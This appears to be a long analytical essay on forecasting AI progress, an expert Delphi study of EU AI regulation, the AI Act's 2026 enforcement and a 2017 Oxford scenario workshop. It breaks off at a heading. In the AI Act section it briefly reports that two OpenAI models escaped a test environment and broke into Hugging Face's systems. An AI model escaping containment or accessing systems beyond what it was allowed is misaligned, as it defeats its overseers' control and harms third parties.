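The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 90 percent to one event, 70 percent to a second and 20 percent to a third, and only the first happens, the scores are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, for an average of 0.18. A forecaster who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

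Squaring the difference means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70 percent likely, and says so, has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Her expected score worsens to 0.30 if she says 100 percent and to 0.25 if she says 50 percent.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The Brier score rewards calibration and also rewards distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

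By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, and FRI published the results that September. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, with no statistically significant difference. FRI also found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on these questions and how much they worried about the distant future. The results so far therefore do not show whose extinction forecasts to believe, which had been the hope for the short-range questions.

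The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (questions from many academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Specialists had given probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent to the results that AI systems achieved, and superforecasters had given 9, 7 and 20 percent. The largest error concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Specialists had put the chance of this at 8.6 percent and superforecasters at 2.3 percent. The superforecasters' estimate would have a Brier score of about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

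LEAP's experts again underestimated AI progress in late 2025. They predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. A reader of FRI's post noted that the set had only 15 problems, so the score represents five correct answers, and some of the jump may be luck. Still, when these panels have been wrong about AI capabilities, they have mostly underestimated them. Someone using the panels to decide when a safeguard must be ready would be wise to plan for a date earlier than the median forecast.

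### A Millennium Prize problem by 2027

Later events have tested the forecasts on one LEAP question. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven mathematical problems, and by mid-2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025, FRI asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the others. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median forecast among 277 experts was 10 percent by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. For 2027, a quarter of the experts said 3 percent or less and a tenth said about 45 percent or more.

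Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Experts with low forecasts answered that gifted teenagers can solve olympiad questions in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Many of these experts thought current AI could not produce the new concepts required.

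In November 2026 AI made possible a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. This looks like a clear "yes" to the question for 2027, more than a year early, but the question may well resolve "no" under FRI's rule.

The rule requires credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI found a solution, or that people found one with substantial help from AI. Help is substantial if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that AI's part was original and important and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. Without credible reports from the institute, the answer is "no", regardless of headlines or the judgement of other mathematicians.

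In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and LEAP co-author, explained how he interpreted this question. He found that the Clay Institute considers a problem solved only after a qualifying outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A "yes" by the end of 2027 would therefore have required publication by the end of 2025. Mayland gave probabilities of 2 percent for 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040.

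On that reading, a proof from November 2026 cannot qualify before November 2028, and the question for 2027 resolves "no". The question for 2030 might also resolve "no", because the institute took over seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, and the same delay here would last until late 2033. But the rule as written refers only to reports that a solution "has been found", not to the prize, so a public statement by the institute in 2027 might be enough. FRI would have to decide. A forecaster who said 10 percent would receive a Brier score of 0.01 if the question resolved "no" and 0.81 if it resolved "yes". Mayland would receive 0.0004 or 0.96.

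If the question does resolve "yes", that would show almost nothing about whether the panel is well calibrated, because events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten. To test calibration, FRI would need dozens of questions to which experts gave about 10 percent, preferably on unrelated subjects. Errors in AI forecasts tend to be correlated, because one unexpected jump in capability can make many forecasts wrong at once. This correlation also weakens the evidence from the benchmarks, although the pattern of misses there is harder to dismiss than any single miss.

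A single event can provide more evidence about which expert was closer to the truth. If one expert gave a probability of 45 percent and another gave 3 percent, the event happening multiplies the odds in favour of the first expert's view by fifteen. This holds only if both were forecasting the same thing, and many of the experts were not. Some gave low forecasts for 2027 because they doubted that AI could do the mathematics, while others, like Mayland, did so because of the Clay Institute's rules. The proof weakens the first group's argument but does not affect the second's, even though both groups may have given the same number.

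The proof is harder to reconcile with the 2023 Grace survey, which set no such conditions. Researchers estimated when AI could feasibly solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance within 27 years. The forecasting website Metaculus had a stricter question than either. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast, from only 17 people, was December 2035.

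### How the panel changed its mind in 2026

In the summer of 2025, FRI asked its LEAP panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. FRI repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

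*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that the average answer among experts who responded both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed. Fifteen percent of participants went up by more than one level, while 11 percent went down by more than one. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent. These are modest revisions for a year of rapid progress. They could reflect steadiness or reluctance to let go of an earlier answer, and FRI cannot use accuracy scores to determine which, because the question can never be settled objectively.

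In the same wave, FRI asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that AGI did arrive, the median year was 2050. Because that date is conditional, someone who held both median views would give AGI only a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and would not reach even odds until some time between 2050 and 2065.

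One near-term forecast looked outdated within days. Experts had predicted the length of software tasks that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, but a measurement published before the survey closed was already close to their median.

The next wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered harm from AI. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. In conditional forecasts reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves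 less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures first.

Experts in the same wave also gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 percent chance by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. The ruling follows the question's wording, but the suspension very nearly met the condition, which matters to anyone using the forecast to judge how soon governments will intervene.

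### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts of this kind themselves. FRI's ForecastBench puts the same questions to AI systems and compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters. In July 2026, FRI reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. It ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events and require more judgement than extending a price series does.

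The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and had to extrapolate their performance to newer questions. It planned to collect new answers in autumn 2026. "Statistically indistinguishable" is also a weak finding, since a small enough sample would make any two forecasters indistinguishable.

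Metaculus compares AI systems with ten professional forecasters who answer the same questions at the same time, which makes the test fairer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin was 20 points. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots lost by about 12 points, so adding more opinions helps only if the additions are good, and a survey may not be reliable just because thousands of people answered it.

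AI agents have also done well in other competitions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) noted in August that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, and withdrew his view of a year earlier that they could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with a company that makes such agents. Good Judgment, which certifies superforecasters, has the opposite interest. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it complained that FRI's summary of a February survey on when AI would beat superforecasters had lost the nuance of the full report. The company recommends combining people with AI.

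For governments, the practical difference between AI and human forecasters is speed and price. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It read websites for five minutes and answered 7 percent. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that a team of superforecasters would take weeks and charge thousands of dollars. A ministry could put hundreds of questions to an AI forecaster in a morning and repeat them every month.

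But the evidence for parity comes mainly from questions that resolve within weeks or months, and nobody has scored an AI system or a person on forecasts for 2040. Alexander also lists conditional forecasts as an open problem. Policymakers need these most, because they want to know what will happen if they act, but such forecasts are hard to check. If a government asks what a licensing law would do and then doesn't pass it, the forecast never resolves, and if it does pass the law, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

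### What policymakers have done with the numbers

It is hard to name a law or regulation based on any of these figures. The US intelligence agencies' research arm funded the tournament that first identified superforecasters, so governments have taken an interest in the method. But neither the Grace surveys nor LEAP is as closely linked to a particular decision as the Oxford workshop is to the release of GPT-2.

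Part of the reason may be the choice of questions. An official who knows the year in which machines will outperform everybody still does not know whether to license models, fund a safety institute or do nothing. LEAP's forecasts of electricity use or cybercrime are closer to the work of government departments, such as planning power stations. Its conditional forecasts compare slow progress with rapid progress, but a minister cannot simply choose between them. Forecasts comparing the effects of two policies would be more useful, but harder to produce.

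In a survey published in July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts how power over AI and the institutions that govern it would look in 2035. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that more than 80 percent expected governance to be fragmented, and only 5 percent thought that domestic regulators and courts would keep pace with AI. Three quarters expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states.

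These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. For example, 54 percent predicted that the ability to build the most advanced AI would spread to dozens of states and other actors, and 46 percent predicted that it would stay with a few. This split could come from two camps that are each nearly certain, as the council suspects, or from 350 people who would all have said "about even" if they had been able to. Unlike LEAP's format, the council's cannot distinguish between these cases. Without precise resolution rules, it will also be impossible to score the council's respondents in 2035.

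Still, the council asked what would make governments act, a question the forecasting panels have mostly not addressed. More than 70 percent of its respondents named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. LEAP's experts gave a 62 percent chance of a major harmful event by 2050 and, if one happened, even odds that it would come by 2035. Together, these two estimates imply about a 31 percent chance of such an event by 2035. The two surveys define the event differently, so the comparison is loose. But if both groups are roughly right, governments that wait for an accident before they act will probably still be waiting in 2035, when AI will be much more advanced and, if Collingridge was right, much harder to control.

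## A Delphi study of European AI regulation

In the spring of 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues from Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, and the University of Turku asked 29 specialists which AI policies they wanted in Europe and which they expected. Forecasting panels, by contrast, have mostly asked experts what AI will do. The researchers used a method called a Policy Delphi, and in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) they write that they believe theirs was the first to assess the governance of AI itself.

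### How a Delphi works

In an ordinary Delphi study, panellists anonymously answer the same questionnaire. The organisers then send the panel a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them. Everyone answers again, and may change their mind or explain why they haven't. The organisers repeat this until the answers settle, and report the result as the group's estimate.

Suppose ten people estimate how many staff a new AI regulator will need. Nine say between 50 and 100, and one woman says 400. In a meeting she might keep quiet, especially if her boss had just said 60. In a Delphi study she gives her reason anonymously, and the other nine read that testing one large model takes a team months. Some of them raise their estimates. She lowers hers after reading that contractors will do much of the testing.

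Averaging the panel's answers works when a question has a correct answer, such as how many staff the regulator will need, but it would not help settle whether Europe should have the regulator at all. Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi in 1970 for questions like the second. The organisers recruit people likely to disagree, collect as many options and arguments as they can, and have the panel rate each option on several scales, such as how desirable and how feasible it is. Later rounds are meant to show what the disagreement is about. The 2017 Oxford workshop had separated useful measures from tractable ones for much the same reason.

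### The panel and its answers

Ojanen's team tested its questions at a round table in Brussels in October 2023. In April 2024 it invited 203 people who had published or worked on AI policy, from universities, think tanks, industry and the EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second, which closed on 18 June. Twelve answered both. Of the 29 respondents, ten came from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, nine from universities, seven from the European Commission and Parliament, and three from industry.

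In the first round, panellists read eight statements about the future and rated each from 1 to 5 twice, for probability (very unlikely to very likely) and for desirability (very undesirable to very desirable). They could add comments. The average scores were:

| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 4.18 | 1.67 |
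| The European AI Office will become a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach will prove future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems will be central to Europe's success | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| Robust global AI governance will exist by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU will set up new forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels | 2.82 | 4.14 |
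| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on ever larger models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| EU regulation will hinder innovation and drive companies and skilled workers away | 2.64 | 1.86 |

The second round asked the panel how important various measures were and whether they agreed with specific policies. It did not repeat these statements, and it mentioned the first-round results only in general terms. The results therefore do not show how opinions changed between rounds, which is normally one of the main things researchers learn from a Delphi study.

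### Wanted but not expected

Ojanen and colleagues call their main finding a desirability-probability gap. Panellists most wanted global governance and citizen participation, but rated both slightly below the midpoint for probability. They rated governments falling behind as both the most likely development and the least desirable.

The two most desired policies were among the least probable, as the study concludes, but the pattern is weaker across the whole table. Of the six policies that panellists favoured on average, severe restrictions on large models were both the least desired and the least probable. Citizen participation scored 0.41 points lower for probability than a powerful AI Office, a total difference of nine scale steps across 22 panellists. The midpoint of the probability scale was labelled "neutral", so panellists who chose it may have meant even odds or that they didn't know.

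The study also defines consensus loosely. It adds the shares of answers at two neighbouring points on the scale and calls any total above 80 percent high consensus. When asked about restricting large models, 41 percent of respondents answered "unlikely" and 41 percent "neutral", which counted as high consensus.

A gap like this would probably appear in any field, because governments tend to have already adopted the policies that are both popular and easy, so researchers don't ask about them. Ojanen and colleagues accept that the problem isn't unique to AI, but suggest that it is worse there because powerful companies set the pace and talk of an AI race makes the more desirable policies look like a way to lose. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it in the questionnaire.

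They also describe the desired policies as less feasible, but the first round measured only probability, and a policy can be feasible and still unlikely. NASA has assembled lay people to discuss asteroids, so the EU could presumably do the same for AI. Panellists may have doubted that anyone in power would want to do this or would listen to the participants. Many commented that participation should focus on decisions it could affect, to avoid tokenism.

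Citizen participation also came last when panellists ranked five priorities for AI governance, but the average ranks were close to the 3 that random answers would have given. Citizen participation averaged 3.14, and the top priority, trustworthy AI across different sectors, averaged 2.81. The study suggests that experts put technical measures first when forced to choose, but panellists complained that the ranking questions were hard to answer, and the team dropped them from the second round.

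### Enforcement before wording

In the second round, 18 people rated six factors for their importance in keeping EU regulation useful as AI changes. Sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities ranked first, with a mean of 4.44 out of 5, and two thirds of the panel gave them the top score. Updating the rules through delegated and implementing acts, which let the Commission change details without reopening the whole law, ranked second (3.94).

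Factors about the law's design scored lower. A technology-neutral definition of AI, not tied to any particular technique, scored 3.61, as did the risk-based approach. Standards written with industry scored 3.56. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision before they have to comply fully, came last with 3.39, although the EU increasingly relies on them. Panellists also rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, with an average agreement score of 1.95.

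Ojanen and colleagues conclude from this that lasting regulation depends more on implementation and enforcement than on technical detail or scope. Several panellists cited the EU's data protection law, which they thought the Commission had enforced weakly. Ojanen and colleagues also draw on a history of European telecommunications law by Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, who found that continued political commitment mattered more than skilful drafting.

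The scores support a milder version of this claim. The panel rated a way of changing the rules as the second most important factor, so it did care about their content. Panellists could also call resources very important without giving up anything else. The study could have forced a trade-off by asking whether they preferred a hundred more inspectors or a clearer definition of a high-risk system.

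### The AI Act in 2026

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, six weeks after the second round closed. It sets the strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components in machinery, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its first two years are a reasonable test of the panel's view.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses such as recruitment, to December 2027, and by a year for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028. Legislators explained in the preamble that technical standards were behind schedule, as were the national bodies that would supervise companies and certify products.

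The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations for the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Only eight of the 27 national governments had told the Commission their contact point for supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

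This fits the panel's view that institutions would matter more than the text, although the panel had ranked standards only fifth out of six. The text also contributed to the delay. It set general requirements and left much of the technical detail to standards, so companies could not easily prepare without them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus delayed this problem without fixing it. If she is right, better funding for authorities would make enforcement more efficient but would not correct the flaws in the law.

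Enforcement for general-purpose models began on time. Stan (2026) explains in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

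The AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman said the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents. It also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the Act fully by following these requests with evaluations, fines and removal of models from the market.

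Staffing is the panel's main concern. The AI Office has reached the size the Commission planned in 2024, more than 140 people. Over 40 of them work in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone. The Omnibus gave the office more systems to supervise. Its preamble calls for adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

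The Hugging Face break-in is also the best argument against the panel. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and lawyers disagree. If the Act doesn't cover them, more inspectors won't help, and legislators will have to amend it.

Citizen participation has advanced slowly, as the panel expected. In April 2026, 35 organisations and researchers were still asking when the Commission would set up the Act's Advisory Forum, which EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) calls the only formal mechanism for including civil society in implementation. Applications had closed the previous September. The forum has since started work and in November elected one co-chair from a digital rights group and one from an AI company. It gives organisations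 a say, but this is much less citizen participation than a citizen panel would provide.

### What 29 people can represent

The team chose whom to invite, and about one in seven of those invited took part. Ojanen and colleagues argue that a Policy Delphi needs a varied panel more than a representative one, and that theirs was of typical size. This is a good reason to take the comments seriously, since an argument is worth considering even if only one person makes it, but a weaker reason to rely on the averages. If one of 22 panellists changes an answer from 1 to 5, the average rises by 0.18, which is more than the difference between several of the policies in the table.

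In *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, Zable and Verhulst (2026) were more cautious with a similar exercise. They brought together 19 practitioners to identify emerging changes in how people share and govern data. They did not claim that the group was representative or quantify the results.

The shortage of industry respondents matters most for questions about regulation and innovation. Ojanen and colleagues concede that it may have raised the panel's confidence in formal regulation. They think the finding on implementation is less affected because companies also want legal certainty, but that doesn't quite follow, since a company can want clear rules and very few inspectors. Officials may have been biased towards more resources, as some of those invited worked in the Commission department that houses the AI Office. Even if all five officials in the second round gave resources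 the top score, though, the other 13 respondents must have averaged about 4.2, which would still put resources first.

Feedback between rounds may also push panellists to conform. Anonymity protects them from pressure by senior colleagues, but they still see the group's average. A panellist who learns that her scores are far from everyone else's may move towards them because she has met a better argument or because she is tired of explaining herself, and the scores don't show which. FRI's tournament on existential risk suggests that this pressure can be weak, since months of argument barely brought the two sides closer.

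Ojanen's team largely avoided the problem by giving so little feedback. They explain that the first round produced too much material to send back, that they wanted a wide range of options, and that the seven people who joined in the second round had no earlier answers to revise. They found no systematic differences between these newcomers and the twelve returning panellists, but with groups this small they could have detected only a very large difference.

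The drawback was that panellists never had to respond to one another. Their first-round comments gave several reasons for the low expectations of citizen participation and global governance, including slow institutions, rivalry between states and the risk of tokenism. In a second round, panellists could have reviewed these reasons and judged which of the obstacles a better-funded AI Office would remove.

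## A scenario workshop in Oxford in 2017

In June 2017, four months after the workshop on malicious uses, Brundage gathered 11 people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to build scenarios for the future of AI. Unlike the panel in the later Finnish Delphi study, which was given ready-made statements to rate, the participants had to work out for themselves which uncertainties were worth discussing. They did this using a method made famous mainly by the oil company Royal Dutch Shell.

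### Shell and the oil crisis

Government agencies in the United States and France were using scenarios in the 1950s. Shell adopted them in the 1960s, when its planners relied on forecasts of steady growth. In 1965 the company asked Ted Newland in its London office to think about the future and gave him little further guidance. In 1967 he and Pierre Wack, who came from Shell's French business, joined an exercise led by Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute. The exercise described two main worlds for the year 2000, one of free trade and growth and the other of tension, protectionism and state control.

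In *Case study*, Cabanes, Roger and Doganova (2023) explain how Wack and Newland used such contrasts in the early 1970s. The two planners thought an oil shortage and a steep price rise were likely, but senior managers found this hard to accept. The planners therefore also wrote scenarios for the comfortable future the managers expected, and showed how many improbable things would have to happen for it to come true. Jan Choufoer, who co-ordinated Shell's refineries, wanted to invest in equipment that turns heavy oil into petrol and other light fuels, which customers cannot easily replace. The investment would pay off if crude oil became expensive, and in late 1973 its price roughly quadrupled.

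Paltschik (2023), writing from a consultancy, gives the stronger, popular version of this story, in which Shell had risen by the time of the crisis from seventh to second among the seven big Western oil companies, and to first in profitability.

The evidence that scenarios caused this is weak. The claim that they let Shell foresee the price rise comes largely from Wack's own 1985 articles in the *Harvard Business Review*. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, a history based on the company's scenario archives, treats that claim as part of a myth. She also notes that its rival BP had foreseen in a 1967 study that producing countries might restrict supply, and that oil companies in general made spectacular profits after the embargo. High profits alone therefore don't show that Shell was better prepared. The scenarios strengthened Choufoer's case for the refineries, but nobody can tell whether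 he would have won the argument without them.

Shell also used its scenarios to persuade others. According to Andersson, the company gave the first set to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from the oil-producing countries. It is therefore useful to know who paid for a scenario set when reading it.

A later case is better documented. In *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, Vecchiato (2019) followed Shell's ventures in Russia, collecting data from 2002, while events were still unfolding. The scenarios missed several major events, but they drew managers' attention to natural gas, pipelines and a more interventionist government. For almost a decade from 2009, Shell was the only foreign company producing and exporting gas from Russia. However, the study covers only one company and has no comparison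 case. Shell announced its withdrawal from the venture in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Published cases are also a biased sample, because companies rarely publicise their failures. For this reason, Hodgkinson and Wright's *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team* describes a failed exercise and warns that the lack of such accounts could mislead anyone thinking of using the method.

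### The two-by-two matrix

The Oxford workshop used a two-by-two matrix, like the one for the invented release decision. In this method, participants list the factors that might shape the future of their subject, choose two critical uncertainties and write a story for each of the four combinations of outcomes. Every story also includes the important factors they can predict fairly well, such as population ageing.

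The two uncertainties should be independent enough for all four combinations to be plausible. If participants chose the speed of AI progress and the number of jobs that AI can do, two of the combinations would be unlikely, because faster progress would usually let AI do more jobs. The McKinsey Global Institute avoided this problem in its work on automation by pairing technical progress with the rate of adoption, since employers may be slow to use new technology.

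A matrix also has no middle option. Wack warned that managers who see three scenarios along a single line will take the middle one as the most likely, and that managers who see one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario will split the difference, as *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* recounts. He himself preferred three scenarios, two of them describing different worlds and the third describing what managers already expected, to show how fragile their assumptions were. (Some later government exercises have combined more than two uncertainties.)

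### Four worlds

Brundage led the Oxford workshop with Lauren Keeler, a member of his doctoral committee. One participant had prepared a list of possible dimensions, and the group rearranged sticky notes in search of factors that were uncertain, important and open to influence. They settled on two. One was whether countries and companies would compete or co-operate in developing AI. The other was whether AI would become securitised, meaning that governments and others would treat it mainly as a matter of security. Small groups then sketched the four worlds:

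| | Co-operation | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Securitised** | "Collective Security" or "AI Arms Control". Ransomware or an attack by a small group pushes governments to work together. Diplomats, large companies and the military matter more, and universities less. | No name. China, the United States and Western allies compete, with cyber conflict and drone warfare. Governments nationalise AI work, restrict exports and perhaps travel, and treat any basement project as a threat. |
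| **Unsecuritised** | "Moderate AI Progress for the Public Good" or "Nice Happy-Clappy World". Companies compete on products but co-operate on research. Taxes spread the wealth and conflict declines. | "The Market for AI". Investors remain important, and companies sell everything as a service and automate whatever they can collect data about. They share code when it helps them compete. |

Participants associated the unsecuritised, co-operative world with the Human Genome Project, the international public effort to sequence human DNA, and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together. A "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory on the same model, would belong there too. By the workshop's definitions, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, belongs in the securitised, competitive world.

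These analogies are imperfect. The Manhattan Project also involved co-operation among allies, since British and Canadian scientists worked on it, and the Human Genome Project had a private competitor, Celera. To place a project on this axis, participants have to say who is co-operating with whom. The group that sketched the unnamed world ran into this problem when it asked in its notes whether the West would stay together.

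### Why the two axes were worth separating

Brundage found that the workshop's participants had to separate competition from military interest, which earlier discussions of AI governance had treated as a single thing, as people who talk about an AI "arms race" often do. Combining them leaves only two possible futures, peaceful scientific co-operation and an arms race. Separating them adds two more. Companies can compete fiercely without any army being interested, and rival governments can co-operate because they see a technology as dangerous, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to limit nuclear weapons.

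The distinction affects policy. Someone who merges the two ideas might try to prevent a race by keeping defence ministries out of AI, but in "The Market for AI" this would leave the companies racing one another. They might also give up on a CERN for AI once governments began to treat AI as a security matter, but in the "Collective Security" world a joint laboratory could still work if it had inspectors and limits on what it published. Its founders would do better to write those limits into its charter than to promise to publish everything and restrict publication later.

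The workshop's two axes partly overlap. Brundage gives closed research as an example of competition and classified research as an example of securitisation, so a secretive laboratory could count towards either. The motive might distinguish them, since companies usually hide results from rivals and governments usually hide them from enemies, but outsiders often can't tell what the motive is.

The exercise also gave Brundage the idea that decisions made today can change who has power over later decisions. If AI comes to be treated as a security issue, for example, academics may lose influence to governments, and would then have less say in whether to reverse the change. Brundage says this idea had not explicitly featured in his earlier writing on AI governance.

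### What the survey could show

Participants answered a survey before and after the workshop, and nine of the 11 completed both. On average they expected a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2048. Brundage compares this to the mid-century dates in the larger surveys by Grace and her colleagues, but he asked when machines would outperform workers at most tasks, whereas they asked about every task. The Oxford group was forecasting an easier milestone, so the similar dates are weaker confirmation than they appear.

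Eight of the nine respondents called the AI field of 2017 mostly open, meaning that researchers shared their ideas and results widely and quickly, and the ninth called it completely open. Asked how open it should be around the time that high-level machine intelligence is developed, two wanted it completely open, one mostly open, two an even mixture and four mostly closed. Brundage suggests that AI experts may broadly agree about present norms while disagreeing about what they want. That fits these answers, but the respondents also disagreed about how concentrated AI capabilities already were. Five called them highly concentrated, three saw an even mixture and one thought them mostly distributed.

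Before the workshop, Brundage sent Keeler a list of hypotheses. One was that participants would become less confident in the futures they expected. Their mean confidence, on a scale from 0 (a random choice) to 100 (absolute certainty), was 58.75 before the workshop and 58.59 after it.

The workshop may still have had an effect. Brundage doesn't report how much individual answers moved, but if the changes in participants' average confidence had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for nine people would run from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 11. The workshop could then have made people much less confident, much more confident, or neither. A calculation made beforehand had suggested that such a small group was unlikely to produce a statistically significant result.

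There was no control group, so even with more participants, any change in answers could have come from a news story or from answering the same questions twice. Brundage had planned a comparison with people who did a modelling exercise instead, but that group never answered the same survey. The questions were also a poor match for what the workshop produced. They covered openness, the concentration of capabilities and the role of governments, but not international co-operation, so a participant could have learned to separate co-operation from securitisation without changing any answers.

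The written comments are more informative, though participants were reporting their own learning to the organiser. One participant "had a better appreciation for China after the workshop". Another began to consider a wider variety of scenarios. A third had learned relevant things but wasn't sure that this had changed any preferences. The notes also include research topics that were new to some attendees, such as where computing hardware is made and whether cryptography could let a developer prove something about an AI system without revealing the rest of it.

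### Two policy papers and a shortage of time

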